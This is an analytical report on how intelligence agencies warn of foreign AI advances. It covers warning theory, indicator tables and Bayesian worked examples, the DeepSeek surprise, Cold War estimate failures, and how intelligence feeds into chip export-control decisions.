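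An estimate is a judgement about something that analysts don't know for certain. Sherman Kent, who helped build the CIA's system of national estimates, illustrated this in *Words of Estimative Probability* with a briefing officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer points to a new airfield, which is a fact. He says it is almost certainly military, a judgement about something knowable. He adds that its owners will probably lengthen the runways, although they may not have decided yet. The equivalents for AI would be a photograph of a data hall, a judgement that it holds AI chips, and a forecast that an army will use them. An estimate can be reassuring, but a warning is always about a danger that somebody must decide how to respond to.

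### What a warning must contain

A strategic warning must describe a threat specifically enough for people to tell later whether it happened. "China is making rapid progress in AI" is too vague, because almost any news would confirm it. Grabo also disliked statements that an enemy could attack if it chose to, since readers may take them to mean that the enemy has not yet decided.

A warning also has to make the probability clear. In March 1951 a US national intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior State Department official took it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

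Kent then proposed fixed meanings for such phrases. "Probable" would mean about 75 percent and "almost certain" about 93 percent, and analysts would save "possible" for important dangers whose odds they could not estimate. Some colleagues found this artificial, and he never got his table printed in the estimates. The agencies adopted a common scale much later. Under a 2015 directive, "likely" or "probably" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent.

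A warning also needs a time frame, though seldom an exact date. Grabo considered timing the hardest thing to predict. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, so an analyst who had forecast an attack in May would have been right about the danger but wrong about the date. For AI, "within the next twelve months" is about as precise as anyone could honestly be.

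Finally, the warning has to reach someone who can act on it. Grabo wrote that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also realise that it is a warning. In November 1950, ten days before the main Chinese offensive in Korea, an interagency committee in Washington judged that China would probably intervene on a large scale, but nobody halted the American advance or prepared defences.

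Grabo counts a case like that as a failure of warning, however good the analysis was. Davis is more forgiving. He says officials received and believed strategic warning of al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001 but did not pay for enough protection, and that decisions about protection belong to policymakers. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures. It seems fairest to ask whether the recipient could have acted and to judge separately whether they did.

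The right recipient of a warning about AI is often outside the government. The Commerce Department can tighten chip export rules, but only a power company can repair its own software, and only an AI developer can secure its own model.

### What governments would want warning of

Analysts prepare for a threat by listing indicators, the steps they would expect a rival to take if the danger were real. Grabo distinguishes an indicator from an indication, which is evidence that one of those steps is happening. For example, if the indicator is that leading researchers stop publishing, a report that eleven people at one Beijing laboratory have stopped since March would be an indication.

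No American agency appears to have published such a list for foreign AI. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes two of the dangers that would belong on it. One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding security flaws that its owner could disable an enemy's networks in a single first strike. The other is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI. The indicators in this table illustrate what a fuller list might contain.

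| Danger | Possible indicators | How early could analysts see them? |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump in capability | A developer receives several times its usual number of chips; it delays a planned open-weight release; a new model scores far above the trend on unpublished tests | Chips: months ahead. Delay: days or weeks. Scores: usually after the jump |
| A hidden state programme | Well-known researchers stop publishing at about the same time; factories make more chips than known owners hold; a large building with heavy cooling has no commercial owner | Researchers and chips: perhaps months ahead. New building: a year or more. Converted building: probably not in time |
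| Military or cyber use | Army units invite bids for AI servers on closed networks; troops rehearse with AI-directed weapons; hackers work faster than human teams could | Bids and rehearsals: months ahead. Hacking: once attacks have begun |
| Theft of a leading model | Foreign recruiters approach staff with access to the model; an employee copies unusual files; a rival's model behaves almost identically | Approaches: perhaps months ahead. Copying: hours or days, if at all. Similar behaviour: too late |
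| AI research that speeds itself up | A developer moves chips from customers to its own experiments; staff say that AI now designs most of those experiments; each new model improves faster without more chips | Chips and staff: months ahead, but mainly through informants or interception. Faster improvement: after two or three releases |

Test scores are the best evidence of a jump in capability, but they usually come out at the same time as the new model. Officials who relied on public testing had no proof that Moonshot had caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking until the British results of December 2026.

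Theft gives even less warning, because a thief only has to copy a model's files. Gladstone AI, an American AI security consultancy, reported in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, according to The Washington Times (2025). Gladstone based its report on interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence officers, hackers and others. Even if Gladstone is right, a spy inside a company may not be able to reach its best model, so a company that finds evidence of spying should tighten access at once, without waiting for proof of theft.

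Self-accelerating research is probably the hardest of these dangers to warn of. A developer could let AI run most of its experiments without buying more chips or constructing new buildings. Outsiders would see only that its models were improving faster, which could also result from better data, a new method or distillation. Later releases would make the cause clearer, but waiting for them would leave less time to respond.

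Recorded Future (2025), a security company, advised governments to watch advances by Chinese AI companies, research spending, new applications and patents. These widely used measures help show the general direction of Chinese AI, but they are weak indicators of a secret programme because they would probably rise whether or not one existed.

Grabo drew her indicators from logic, a rival's doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. No country has yet had a crisis over a secret frontier AI programme, so analysts lack the kind of experience she valued most. She also expected to see only a fraction of the indicators on any list, even before a major war. She wrote that ticking off items had never produced a warning, so someone still has to judge what the observed indicators mean together.

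### How much should an indicator change an analyst's mind?

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is one way to work this out. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Analysts estimate a 2 percent chance that a certain country has a hidden frontier AI programme, then learn that several of its best researchers have stopped publishing. They would expect to see this 60 percent of the time if the programme existed and 5 percent of the time if it did not, perhaps because a private company had hired the researchers and told them to keep quiet.

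Of 20,000 hypothetical countries in the same position, 400 have a programme and 19,600 do not. The researchers go quiet in 240 of the countries with a programme and in 980 of those without.

| Evidence so far | Countries with a programme | Countries without one | Chance of a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 19,600 | 2% |
| Researchers stop publishing | 240 | 980 | 20% |
| A second, independent indicator | 144 | 49 | 75% |

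Four in five alarms based on one indicator are still false, because far more countries lack a programme than have one. Suppose analysts then find a large building with heavy cooling and no known owner, and this indicator has the same 60 and 5 percent rates as the first. The chance that the country has a programme rises to about 75 percent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

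new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a programme ÷ chance of the evidence if there is not)

The starting odds are 2/98, and each indicator multiplies them by 60/5, or 12. One indicator raises the odds to 0.245, a probability of 19.7 percent. Two raise them to 2.94, a probability of 74.6 percent.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two reports are independent. Suppose both came from one informant, who would have told both stories whether or not they were true. The second report then adds nothing, and the probability that the programme exists stays at 20 percent. An analyst who treated the reports as independent would put it at 75 percent.

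Two indicators often share some of their evidence but not all of it. For example, two imagery teams might use different photographs but the same mistaken list of building owners. Suppose that once the first indicator has appeared, the second follows 80 percent of the time if there is a programme and 50 percent of the time if there is not. The second indicator then multiplies the odds of a programme by only 1.6, which raises the probability to 28 percent.

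Newspapers are a common source of false confirmation. Grabo points out that much press reporting on foreign threats comes from leaks and briefings by officials, so it often repeats what the government already knows. A story about a secret Chinese laboratory may seem to confirm an agency's report when it is actually based on that report.

The result also depends on the analyst's starting probability, which is often little more than a guess. An analyst who started at 10 percent would reach 57 percent after one indicator and 94 percent after two independent ones. A colleague who started at 0.5 percent would reach only 6 percent after one and 42 percent after two. The two could agree on all the evidence and still give a leader opposite advice, so analysts should state their starting probabilities.

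The rate of false signals matters just as much. If researchers went quiet in 10 percent of countries without a programme, and the second indicator was equally unreliable, one indicator would raise the probability of a programme from the original 2 percent to 11 percent, and both together would raise it to 42 percent. Nobody has measured such rates for AI because there is no set of known secret programmes to count.

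The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. If analysts look properly and find that the researchers are still publishing, a 2 percent chance of an advance falls to slightly under 1 percent. But the calculation is useless if nobody was looking, or if the government knew that analysts were tracking publications and told its researchers to keep publishing minor papers. Grabo suspected that this kind of arithmetic might even make analysts easier to deceive.

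Grabo describes two attempts to apply the method to past cases. Using the evidence available by mid-November 1950, it gave odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene in Korea on a large scale. For Soviet missiles in Cuba, the odds moved from more than 3 to 1 against in mid-September 1962 to even in early October, about a week before American officials had proof. Both results are encouraging, but Grabo warned that such retrospective tests leave out the pressure and confusion of the time and often some of the irrelevant reports. She thought the method's main benefit was that it made analysts examine each piece of evidence and explain where they disagreed.

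### False alarms and missed ones

How likely a threat must be before a leader responds depends on the response. In the simplest case, acting costs the same whether or not the threat is real and averts a known amount of damage if it is. A leader should then act when

probability of the threat > cost of acting ÷ damage that acting would avert

Here are three possible responses to the hidden programme, again with invented numbers. The units could be billions of dollars.

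| Response | Cost | Damage averted | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More satellite passes and interviews | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| An emergency ban on chip sales | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Sabotage of the data centre | 180 | 200 | 90% |

The first response is worthwhile even at the original 2 percent probability. One indicator raises the probability to 20 percent, which is too low to justify the ban. Two independent indicators would justify it, but if they partly share a source, the probability is 28 percent, just too low to justify the ban. Because sabotage risks war, it would not be justified even at 75 percent.

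Analysts therefore can't choose one level of confidence at which to issue a warning. They do best to report the probability early and let leaders decide which of the available actions it justifies. Grabo thought officials were most willing to listen to uncertain warnings when they could take some small first step. A 20 percent chance of a secret programme would help a collection manager decide where to point a spare satellite, but it would be a poor reason to stop billions of dollars' worth of trade.

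RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers foresaw many of the trends behind recent crises but mostly failed to plan for their worst forms. That is a good argument for preparations that would help in many situations, such as emergency plans and better computer security, but a weaker one for measures that would do serious harm if the worst did not happen.

The formula also leaves out the harm done by false alarms. Davis notes that officials remember warnings that came to nothing and become slower to act on new ones. An agency that repeatedly raised false alarms about Chinese breakthroughs would soon lose its readers. A missed threat may do far more damage, but nobody can count the threats that a government failed to notice and that never materialised.

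Analysts within the agencies have an incentive to stay silent. Grabo found that supervisors forgave an analyst who failed to predict something more readily than one who predicted something that did not happen. When she asked a senior officer why the agencies had not called the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia probable despite their evidence, he blamed the fear of being wrong. She wrote that most warning specialists would rather raise several false alarms than miss an attack. Grabo was a career warning specialist herself, and an official who has to fund each response might accept fewer false alarms.

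Grabo also suspected analysts of softening their warnings when they thought the government would not or should not act. An analyst who does this is making a policy decision that belongs to somebody else. Policy can also distort intelligence, when an official who wants a particular policy asks only for evidence that supports it. Jay Clayton, who has jobs in both intelligence and AI policy, will have to guard against both problems.

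### Do the annual threat assessments give warning?

Each year the American agencies publish an unclassified assessment of threats to the country. The 2026 edition describes part of its purpose as "strategic warning". The table applies the four tests to what the 2025 and 2026 editions say about Chinese AI, and to a public statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies in June 2026.

| Document | Stated threat | Probability | Time | Recipient who can act |
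|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 assessment | Partly | Yes, for some judgements | 2030, as China's goal | Congress, in general terms |
| 2026 assessment | Vague | No | 2030, as China's goal | Congress, in general terms |
| Five Eyes statement | Yes, but from no particular country | No | "Months" | Yes, company leaders |

ODNI (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. "Almost certainly" applies to the existence of the strategy, not to its success. The Chinese government had already announced such a strategy in 2017, when it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

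The agencies came closer to a warning in the same edition when they said that the Chinese army "probably plans to use large language models" to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks. They described a specific threat and gave its probability, but they gave no date and did not identify who should respond. They also said that China would struggle to make large numbers of good 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. That estimate is useful, but it describes a limit on Chinese AI rather than a danger.

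A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) repeated the 2030 goal but dropped "almost certainly". It called China the most capable competitor, and wrote that China was "driving AI adoption at scale" and that other powers' "robust progress" was challenging American advantages. The AI section did not mention the Chinese army's plans for language models. It also gave no estimate of the capability gap, although the agencies had had a year of new Chinese models to assess. Defense One noted that it left out disinformation too.

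Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, was no more specific about China when she presented the document to senators on 18 March. She repeated that China was the most capable competitor and did not mention 2030 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard, 2026). Her most concrete example of AI as a threat, which she did not link to China, was an extortion campaign in August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions.

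The agencies can be much more precise in public. In the same 2026 document, they projected that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. A comparable judgement on AI might have given the likely gap between Chinese and American models in March 2027. Missiles are easier to count than model capabilities are to measure, and the agencies have decades of practice at counting them. Even so, CAISI and Epoch AI publish measurements that would support a rough forecast of the gap.

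The assessments might count as strategic warning under Davis's broader definition, which accepts a general description of a danger. But Davis also asks analysts to report important changes in the threat, and it is hard to find one by comparing what the two editions say about Chinese AI. A review in The National Interest (2026) was more favourable. It praised the 2026 edition's treatment of technology and cyber threats overall but criticised its hedging on specific cyber operations already under way.

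An unclassified report to Congress may be the wrong place for a warning. It covers subjects ranging from fentanyl to Arctic shipping, and a detailed judgement on one Chinese laboratory could expose an informant. The agencies offered to give policymakers more information in a classified setting. The public editions are therefore poor evidence of what the agencies told the president about Chinese AI.

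### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security bodies in the Five Eyes countries, including part of the NSA, issued a much more urgent document, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They said they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

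The agencies addressed their warning to company boards and executives, who could act on it. They advised companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new but said it had become urgent. Most of these steps would be worth taking even if the danger arrived late, so executives did not need a precise probability before starting.

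The forecast still has a weakness, because the agencies did not say how confident they were or exactly what would happen within months. The sentence could mean that better models would soon appear, that criminals would soon have them, or that companies' defences would soon fail. The jump in Moonshot's hacking scores between July and December fits the general forecast, but the agencies had set no standard for judging whether the forecast was right.

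The warning also named no country. It was about a technology, and it would have come true whether a criminal gang used an American model or the Chinese state used a Chinese one. That difference hardly matters to a company protecting its network, but an official deciding whether to block a shipment of chips to China would need to know which programme was advancing, how far it had come and whether the chips would speed it up.

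## How well have agencies foreseen foreign AI advances?

American officials had been following DeepSeek for more than a year when its models surprised and alarmed leaders in Washington in January 2025. Since then, officials have told journalists that Chinese models improved faster than the agencies expected. No agency has published a forecast of Chinese model quality precise enough to check, so outsiders have to judge the agencies' record from interviews, testimony and a few public numbers.

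### What people knew about DeepSeek

The Chinese press profiles of 2023 had described DeepSeek's ambitions, and the company revealed more in 2024. In May it released V2, a model so cheap to run that larger Chinese companies cut their prices. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips", according to *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025), a statement to a House subcommittee. On 20 November DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and published mathematics scores close to those of OpenAI's reasoning model. V3 followed in late December. The Cipher Brief noted that SemiAnalysis had also written about DeepSeek several times.

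Pentagon staff downloaded an early release of DeepSeek's code in autumn 2024, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg story. They used the chatbot itself in late January 2025, for at least two days before the Pentagon began blocking it. The Cipher Brief's contributor, however, cited reports that staff had opened the chatbot in the autumn, and took this as a sign that some national security officials knew what it could do. The autumn downloads are weak evidence that anyone was assessing a Chinese competitor, because security teams had not realised that the code came from China and so raised no concern.

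Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the company's Katrina Mulligan and her colleagues also spoke to senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department. They said they believed OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competition, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek caught the world's attention five months after the release, so the estimate was about right. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to be the first to catch up.

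DeepSeek released its finished reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. A week later, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value (Fortune, 2025). Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", and his AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that "we can't be complacent". The Cipher Brief reported that senior figures from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

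Jake Sullivan, formerly Biden's national security adviser, gave a different account a year later. He told CNN's *Amanpour* (2026) that the government had followed DeepSeek for "well more than a year" before the model came out, and that his team regularly sent him memos telling him to watch the company because it was doing serious work. Few people outside government seem to have heard about this. A commentator at the newsletter From the New World recalled that nobody had mentioned DeepSeek to him in Washington in 2024.

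### Did the agencies miss it or fail to explain it?

Fist's testimony supports the view that agencies missed DeepSeek's advances. He told Congress in April 2025 that Washington's first reaction had relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of its models. If an agency had made an independent assessment, officials should have been able to use it in that first reaction.

Sullivan's account suggests that the government anticipated DeepSeek's rise but did not grasp or pass on its significance. He had an obvious interest in making his administration look alert. He was also describing his own White House staff, who could have written their memos from public papers. But his account is specific, and it is more plausible than the idea that nobody in government had noticed a company with such a long public record.

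As Sullivan described them, the memos also fell short of a strategic warning, because they identified a company to watch but did not specify a danger, a probability or a time frame. On present evidence, agencies are more likely to fail to explain a foreign AI advance than to miss it.

The surprise was hard to foresee partly because it had little to do with raw capability. Fist put DeepSeek's most impressive work at about eight months behind the American frontier. V3's reported training cost, $5.6 million for the use of chips, was about a tenth of what comparable American models had cost eight months earlier. Even an analyst who measured V3 correctly would have needed to understand stock markets as well as AI to predict that a free Chinese model that was cheap to train would make investors doubt the value of American data centres.

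The memos could settle most of this question. If one from 2024 gave a likely date for a Chinese reasoning model and discussed the consequences, the failure lay with the people who read it, but if the memos only described an interesting company, the people who wrote them failed to explain why it mattered. It would also help to know whether intelligence agencies wrote any of them, and whether Biden's staff passed them to Trump's. The public can begin requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, but the government can keep classified ones closed for longer. The congressional intelligence committees could ask to see them now.

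### Forecasts before and since

Huawei had caused a similar surprise in August 2023 by releasing a smartphone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Fist argues the phone exposed a blind spot about Chinese manufacturing. Newsio (2025) reports that in December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, still cited SMIC's progress as a case in which "we got caught off guard", though he spoke of a six-nanometre chip.

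The clearest later report of a surprise about AI models came in June 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, after talking to officials, that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated" to the best American models. Axios did not report what the agencies had anticipated, so it is unclear how far off they were. The officials were explaining why the Five Eyes had just issued an urgent public warning, which gave them a reason to stress the speed of progress.

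It is strange to group the Japanese case with China's. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had launched a system that passes work between other companies' publicly available models, and said the system performed about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. If so, the agencies had failed to foresee a new use of existing models, one they could not have discovered by tracking chips or training runs.

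The main Chinese example was GLM-5.2. Axios cited a leaderboard that placed it alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. A few weeks later, CAISI's tests put it about six months behind the American frontier, so an official who relied on the leaderboard would have overestimated it.

Other public forecasts have had mixed results:

- In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, told the Financial Times that China had in effect already won the AI race. That was a large overstatement. American companies still led five years later. By January 2025 Chaillan was running a software platform through which, he said, thousands of Defense Department staff used DeepSeek.
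- The intelligence agencies' March 2025 judgement that China would struggle to mass-produce good 7-nanometre chips looks right so far, since leading Chinese developers still depend on computing that they rent abroad.
- In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis's estimate was about four times as high. Some of the difference may come from parts made in Taiwan that Huawei had stockpiled, which Kessler may not have counted.
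- The House committees' November 2026 warning that China was no longer "safely six months behind" has had only partial support. Moonshot's latest model matched Claude Mythos 5 in British hacking tests within weeks, but Mythos 5 had existed since at least June, which fits a gap of about six months.

Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressionally chartered US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in May 2025 that China was "doing better than we think" and that Americans should always assume its best work was hidden, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His first statement has held up fairly well. The assumption may be prudent for planning, but it cannot be tested as a forecast, because no Chinese release could show that nothing better was hidden.

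### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

American intelligence underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb programme in the 1940s and overestimated Soviet missile numbers a decade later. In both cases analysts measured something they could see, or thought they could, and used it to infer the rest.

| Date of estimate | What American analysts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | First Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 | First test on 29 August 1949 |
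| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | First test on 29 August 1949 |
| September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | The test had taken place three weeks earlier |
| December 1957 | As many as 500 intercontinental missiles possible by the early 1960s | About four launchers in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | About four launchers in 1961 |
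| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | About four launchers |

Analysts forecasting the Soviet atomic bomb focused mostly on uranium supply. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) writes that they relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and assumed that Western export restrictions were keeping equipment out. As they worked, they moved the most probable date for the first bomb later, and their estimates became, in Steury's words, "more precise but less accurate".

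The analysts had good evidence against this view. Beginning in December 1946, an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making distilled calcium pure enough to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States then made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Wartime aerial photographs supported the informant's production figures. But the analysts calculated that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size, and they trusted the ore figures over the calcium evidence. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

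The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union could go faster because it had spies inside that project, had captured German scientists and knew that a bomb would work.

Steury dates the estimate's last appearance to 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. But Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in a paper three days before President Truman announced the test on 23 September. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific and government scientists had been studying it for weeks. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, later said the agency had been wrong by only a "few months". That was generous, because even the earliest date the analysts had considered possible, mid-1950, was about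 ten months after the test, and the date they had called most probable was nearly four years after it.

Fears of a missile gap began after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. American analysts had few photographs of launch sites, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build if their leaders wanted them. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, argued for higher estimates than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. But the first Soviet missile was so cumbersome that Moscow deployed only a handful and waited for a better one. Photographs from the new Corona satellites showed this in 1961.

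AI analysts who rely too heavily on chips could underestimate or overestimate China's progress. If they assume that Chinese developers have few chips and must train models as American companies do, they may underestimate a company that finds a method needing fewer chips, as analysts of the Soviet bomb programme underestimated its scientists. Copying from American models also helps a follower catch up, much as espionage did in the 1940s. Analysts may overestimate China's progress if they assume that every new Chinese data hall is full and working on frontier models, as American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force during the "missile gap".

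Interested parties can still inflate the numbers. American AI companies that want subsidies and officials who want tighter export controls both have a reason to describe China as close behind.

The comparison with the bomb is weaker on secrecy. The Soviet programme was deep inside the country under the security police, and by 1948 CIA officers were reporting that no useful science of any kind was coming out. DeepSeek published its methods and let anyone download its models, so analysts in 2025 had less excuse for failing to foresee its progress than those in 1949 had for missing the bomb.

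AI models also improve every few months, whereas a bomb test is a single event, so AI forecasts should be easier to correct. As long as someone records the forecast, an analyst who overestimates the next Chinese release will find out within a year.

Sullivan told CNN that it is "much easier to count missiles and count warheads" than to determine AI capability. That was true by the time of the arms-control treaties, but the belief in a missile gap had lasted for years because analysts could not yet count Soviet missiles. CAISI's tests now provide roughly the kind of direct evidence about open-weight models that Corona satellites provided about missiles. No publicly known source provides such evidence about models that Chinese companies keep private.

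### Would the proposed reforms help?

Critics most often complain that the agencies watch armies and governments when they should also be watching companies. Warner told intelligence chiefs in 2021 that they had been "a little bit asleep at the switch" about Chinese technology (Roll Call, 2021). In 2025 he said that serious spying on AI, chips and biotechnology had begun only in the previous two or three years. Trump's June 2026 order to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI addresses part of this complaint.

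More spying would not necessarily have helped with DeepSeek, since the best clues were public. House Democrats reached a similar conclusion about the agencies' early work on Covid-19. Their review found "little indication" that expensive secret collection had given policymakers valuable information, according to Fortune (2023), and called for better use of open sources. But open sources can disappear. Analysts of the Soviet bomb programme first hoped to follow it through published papers, and had to abandon that approach when the papers stopped.

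A contributor to The Cipher Brief wants the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, to assess important technologies regularly and brief Congress and the public every year. Publishing the forecasts would at least let outsiders check their accuracy. But an annual AI forecast could be out of date within months, and agencies that expect public criticism may word their forecasts vaguely.

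Another complaint is that analysts have too little contact with American AI companies. The Cipher Brief's contributor explains that agencies treat a call to an American company as "foreign intelligence collection", which triggers a strict review, and argues for looser rules. Those rules exist partly to stop intelligence agencies from spying on Americans, and loosening them would weaken that protection. The DeepSeek case also supports the idea less than it first seems to, because OpenAI talked to senior officials in 2024 and its staff were as surprised as anyone when a Chinese company caught up first. The agencies might have learned more from independent researchers who read Chinese papers and had no product to sell.

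Fist blames a shortage of technical skill. He wants a government team of people who have worked on frontier models and can predict an unreleased model's capabilities, interpret foreign chip designs, and combine secret intelligence with what American developers know. The team would also forecast risks in hacking and biology and help write the technical limits in export controls. He suggests housing it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI, because NIST can hire flexibly and pays fairly well.

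CAISI has since taken on some of this work, mostly by testing models after their release. The harder task Fist describes is predicting unreleased models, and a team at NIST would need regular access to secret reports to do it. Fist acknowledges that NIST's main mission isn't national security. Government pay, even when good, is also far below what AI companies offer.

To support his case, Fist notes that the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, while the median age on the Manhattan Project was 25. But many of the CIA analysts who misjudged the Soviet bomb were nuclear physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. Steury suggests that their training may have led them to trust geological data over an informant's reports. A team of former AI researchers could make the same mistake by trusting benchmark scores over a source inside a Chinese company.

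Staff cuts at ODNI cannot explain the DeepSeek surprise, because they began only afterwards. The cuts could affect later forecasts, though ODNI kept its specialist office for economic security and emerging technology, and supporters of the cuts argue that a smaller agency means less duplication.

The most ambitious proposal in The Cipher Brief is to turn that specialist office into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The center would write analysis from every kind of source, plan collection and act as the agencies' main contact with technology companies. The history of the bomb estimate gives the proposal some support. Nine months before the Soviet test, a committee led by Allen Dulles, a future CIA director, criticised the "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence, and Steury concludes that the main problem was a failure to combine separate pieces of information.

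But the CIA office that misjudged the Soviet bomb programme was itself created to combine reports from other agencies, after the government failed to do so before Pearl Harbor. The office became isolated from those agencies and wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. A new centre would need authority over the agencies that supply its information, and a director willing to spend analysts' time on an obscure Chinese company before anyone in the White House asks about it.

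## How does intelligence enter an export-control decision?

American intelligence agencies supply evidence for export-control decisions, but other departments make the decisions. Secret reports can help at every stage, from writing a rule to prosecuting a smuggler. They are easiest to use when officials are deciding among themselves and hardest in court.

### The Cold War model

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to agree on goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. Intelligence analysts studied what the bloc was buying. In *Intelligence for Economic Defense*, a once-secret article in a CIA journal, Abrahamson noted that communist countries were importing more, although their doctrine favoured self-sufficiency. Much of what they bought was the latest machinery, which saved them the cost of developing their own.

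Even so, the agencies had played only a "marginal role" in regulating technology sales, according to another secret CIA paper. Much better evidence arrived in 1981, when the KGB colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, began spying for France. He photographed 4,000 KGB documents on the Soviet campaign to get Western technology. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer, as Weiss (1996) recounts in *Duping the Soviets*.

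In September 1985 the Pentagon released a paper describing two Soviet programmes. In one, a commission overseeing weapons production collected designers' requests for foreign blueprints, samples and single machines, then assigned the KGB and other services to get them. The commission had roughly half a billion rubles a year to spend, or about $1.4 billion. One request was for documents on three models of IBM's 370 computer, which Soviet engineers were copying. Another, with a budget of up to 170,000 rubles, was for parts and documents to help build a cruise missile's computer memory. The other programme acquired factory equipment in bulk through trade and smuggling. Over about a decade the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics.

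Shopping lists like these show export-control officials what a rival cannot yet make for itself. By 1991 an interagency Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee was collecting such evidence for individual export cases and for reviews of the control lists. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the committee was "not a regulatory or decision-making body", and officials weighed its findings alongside political and other concerns. CoCom dissolved in 1994, but in the United States intelligence staff still supply the evidence and other officials make the decisions.

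### Writing a rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to draw on both classified information, including from the Director of National Intelligence, and public sources when they choose which emerging technologies to control. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would keep it from spreading.

They then need a technical threshold. For AI chips, BIS multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the score is

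989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, on which DeepSeek later trained V3. The H800 had a slower connection than the H100 but did AI calculations about as fast. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from its test, which brought the H800 under the controls.

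Intelligence about Chinese orders for the H800 could have exposed the gap in the rule, but so could Nvidia's published specifications. BIS said publicly that advanced chips could help China's armed forces plan operations and design weapons. It did not say what secret reporting, if any, had led it to choose the 4,800 threshold.

### Judging a licence application

An exporter that needs a licence tells BIS what it wants to send, who will receive it and how they will use it. A 1995 presidential order required the Commerce Department to send all applications to the Defense, State and Energy departments and to an arms control agency that later became part of State. The order also cut the maximum processing time from 120 days to 90, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives.

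Officials in those departments can compare the application with secret reports about the buyer. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company says it will use Nvidia chips to serve local banks. An intercepted message might show that a Chinese AI developer has already reserved the whole data centre.

When the departments disagree, the case can go up through committees to cabinet secretaries and then the president. The 1995 order gave the CIA a seat on these committees but no vote, so an analyst with worrying evidence has to persuade a department that can vote.

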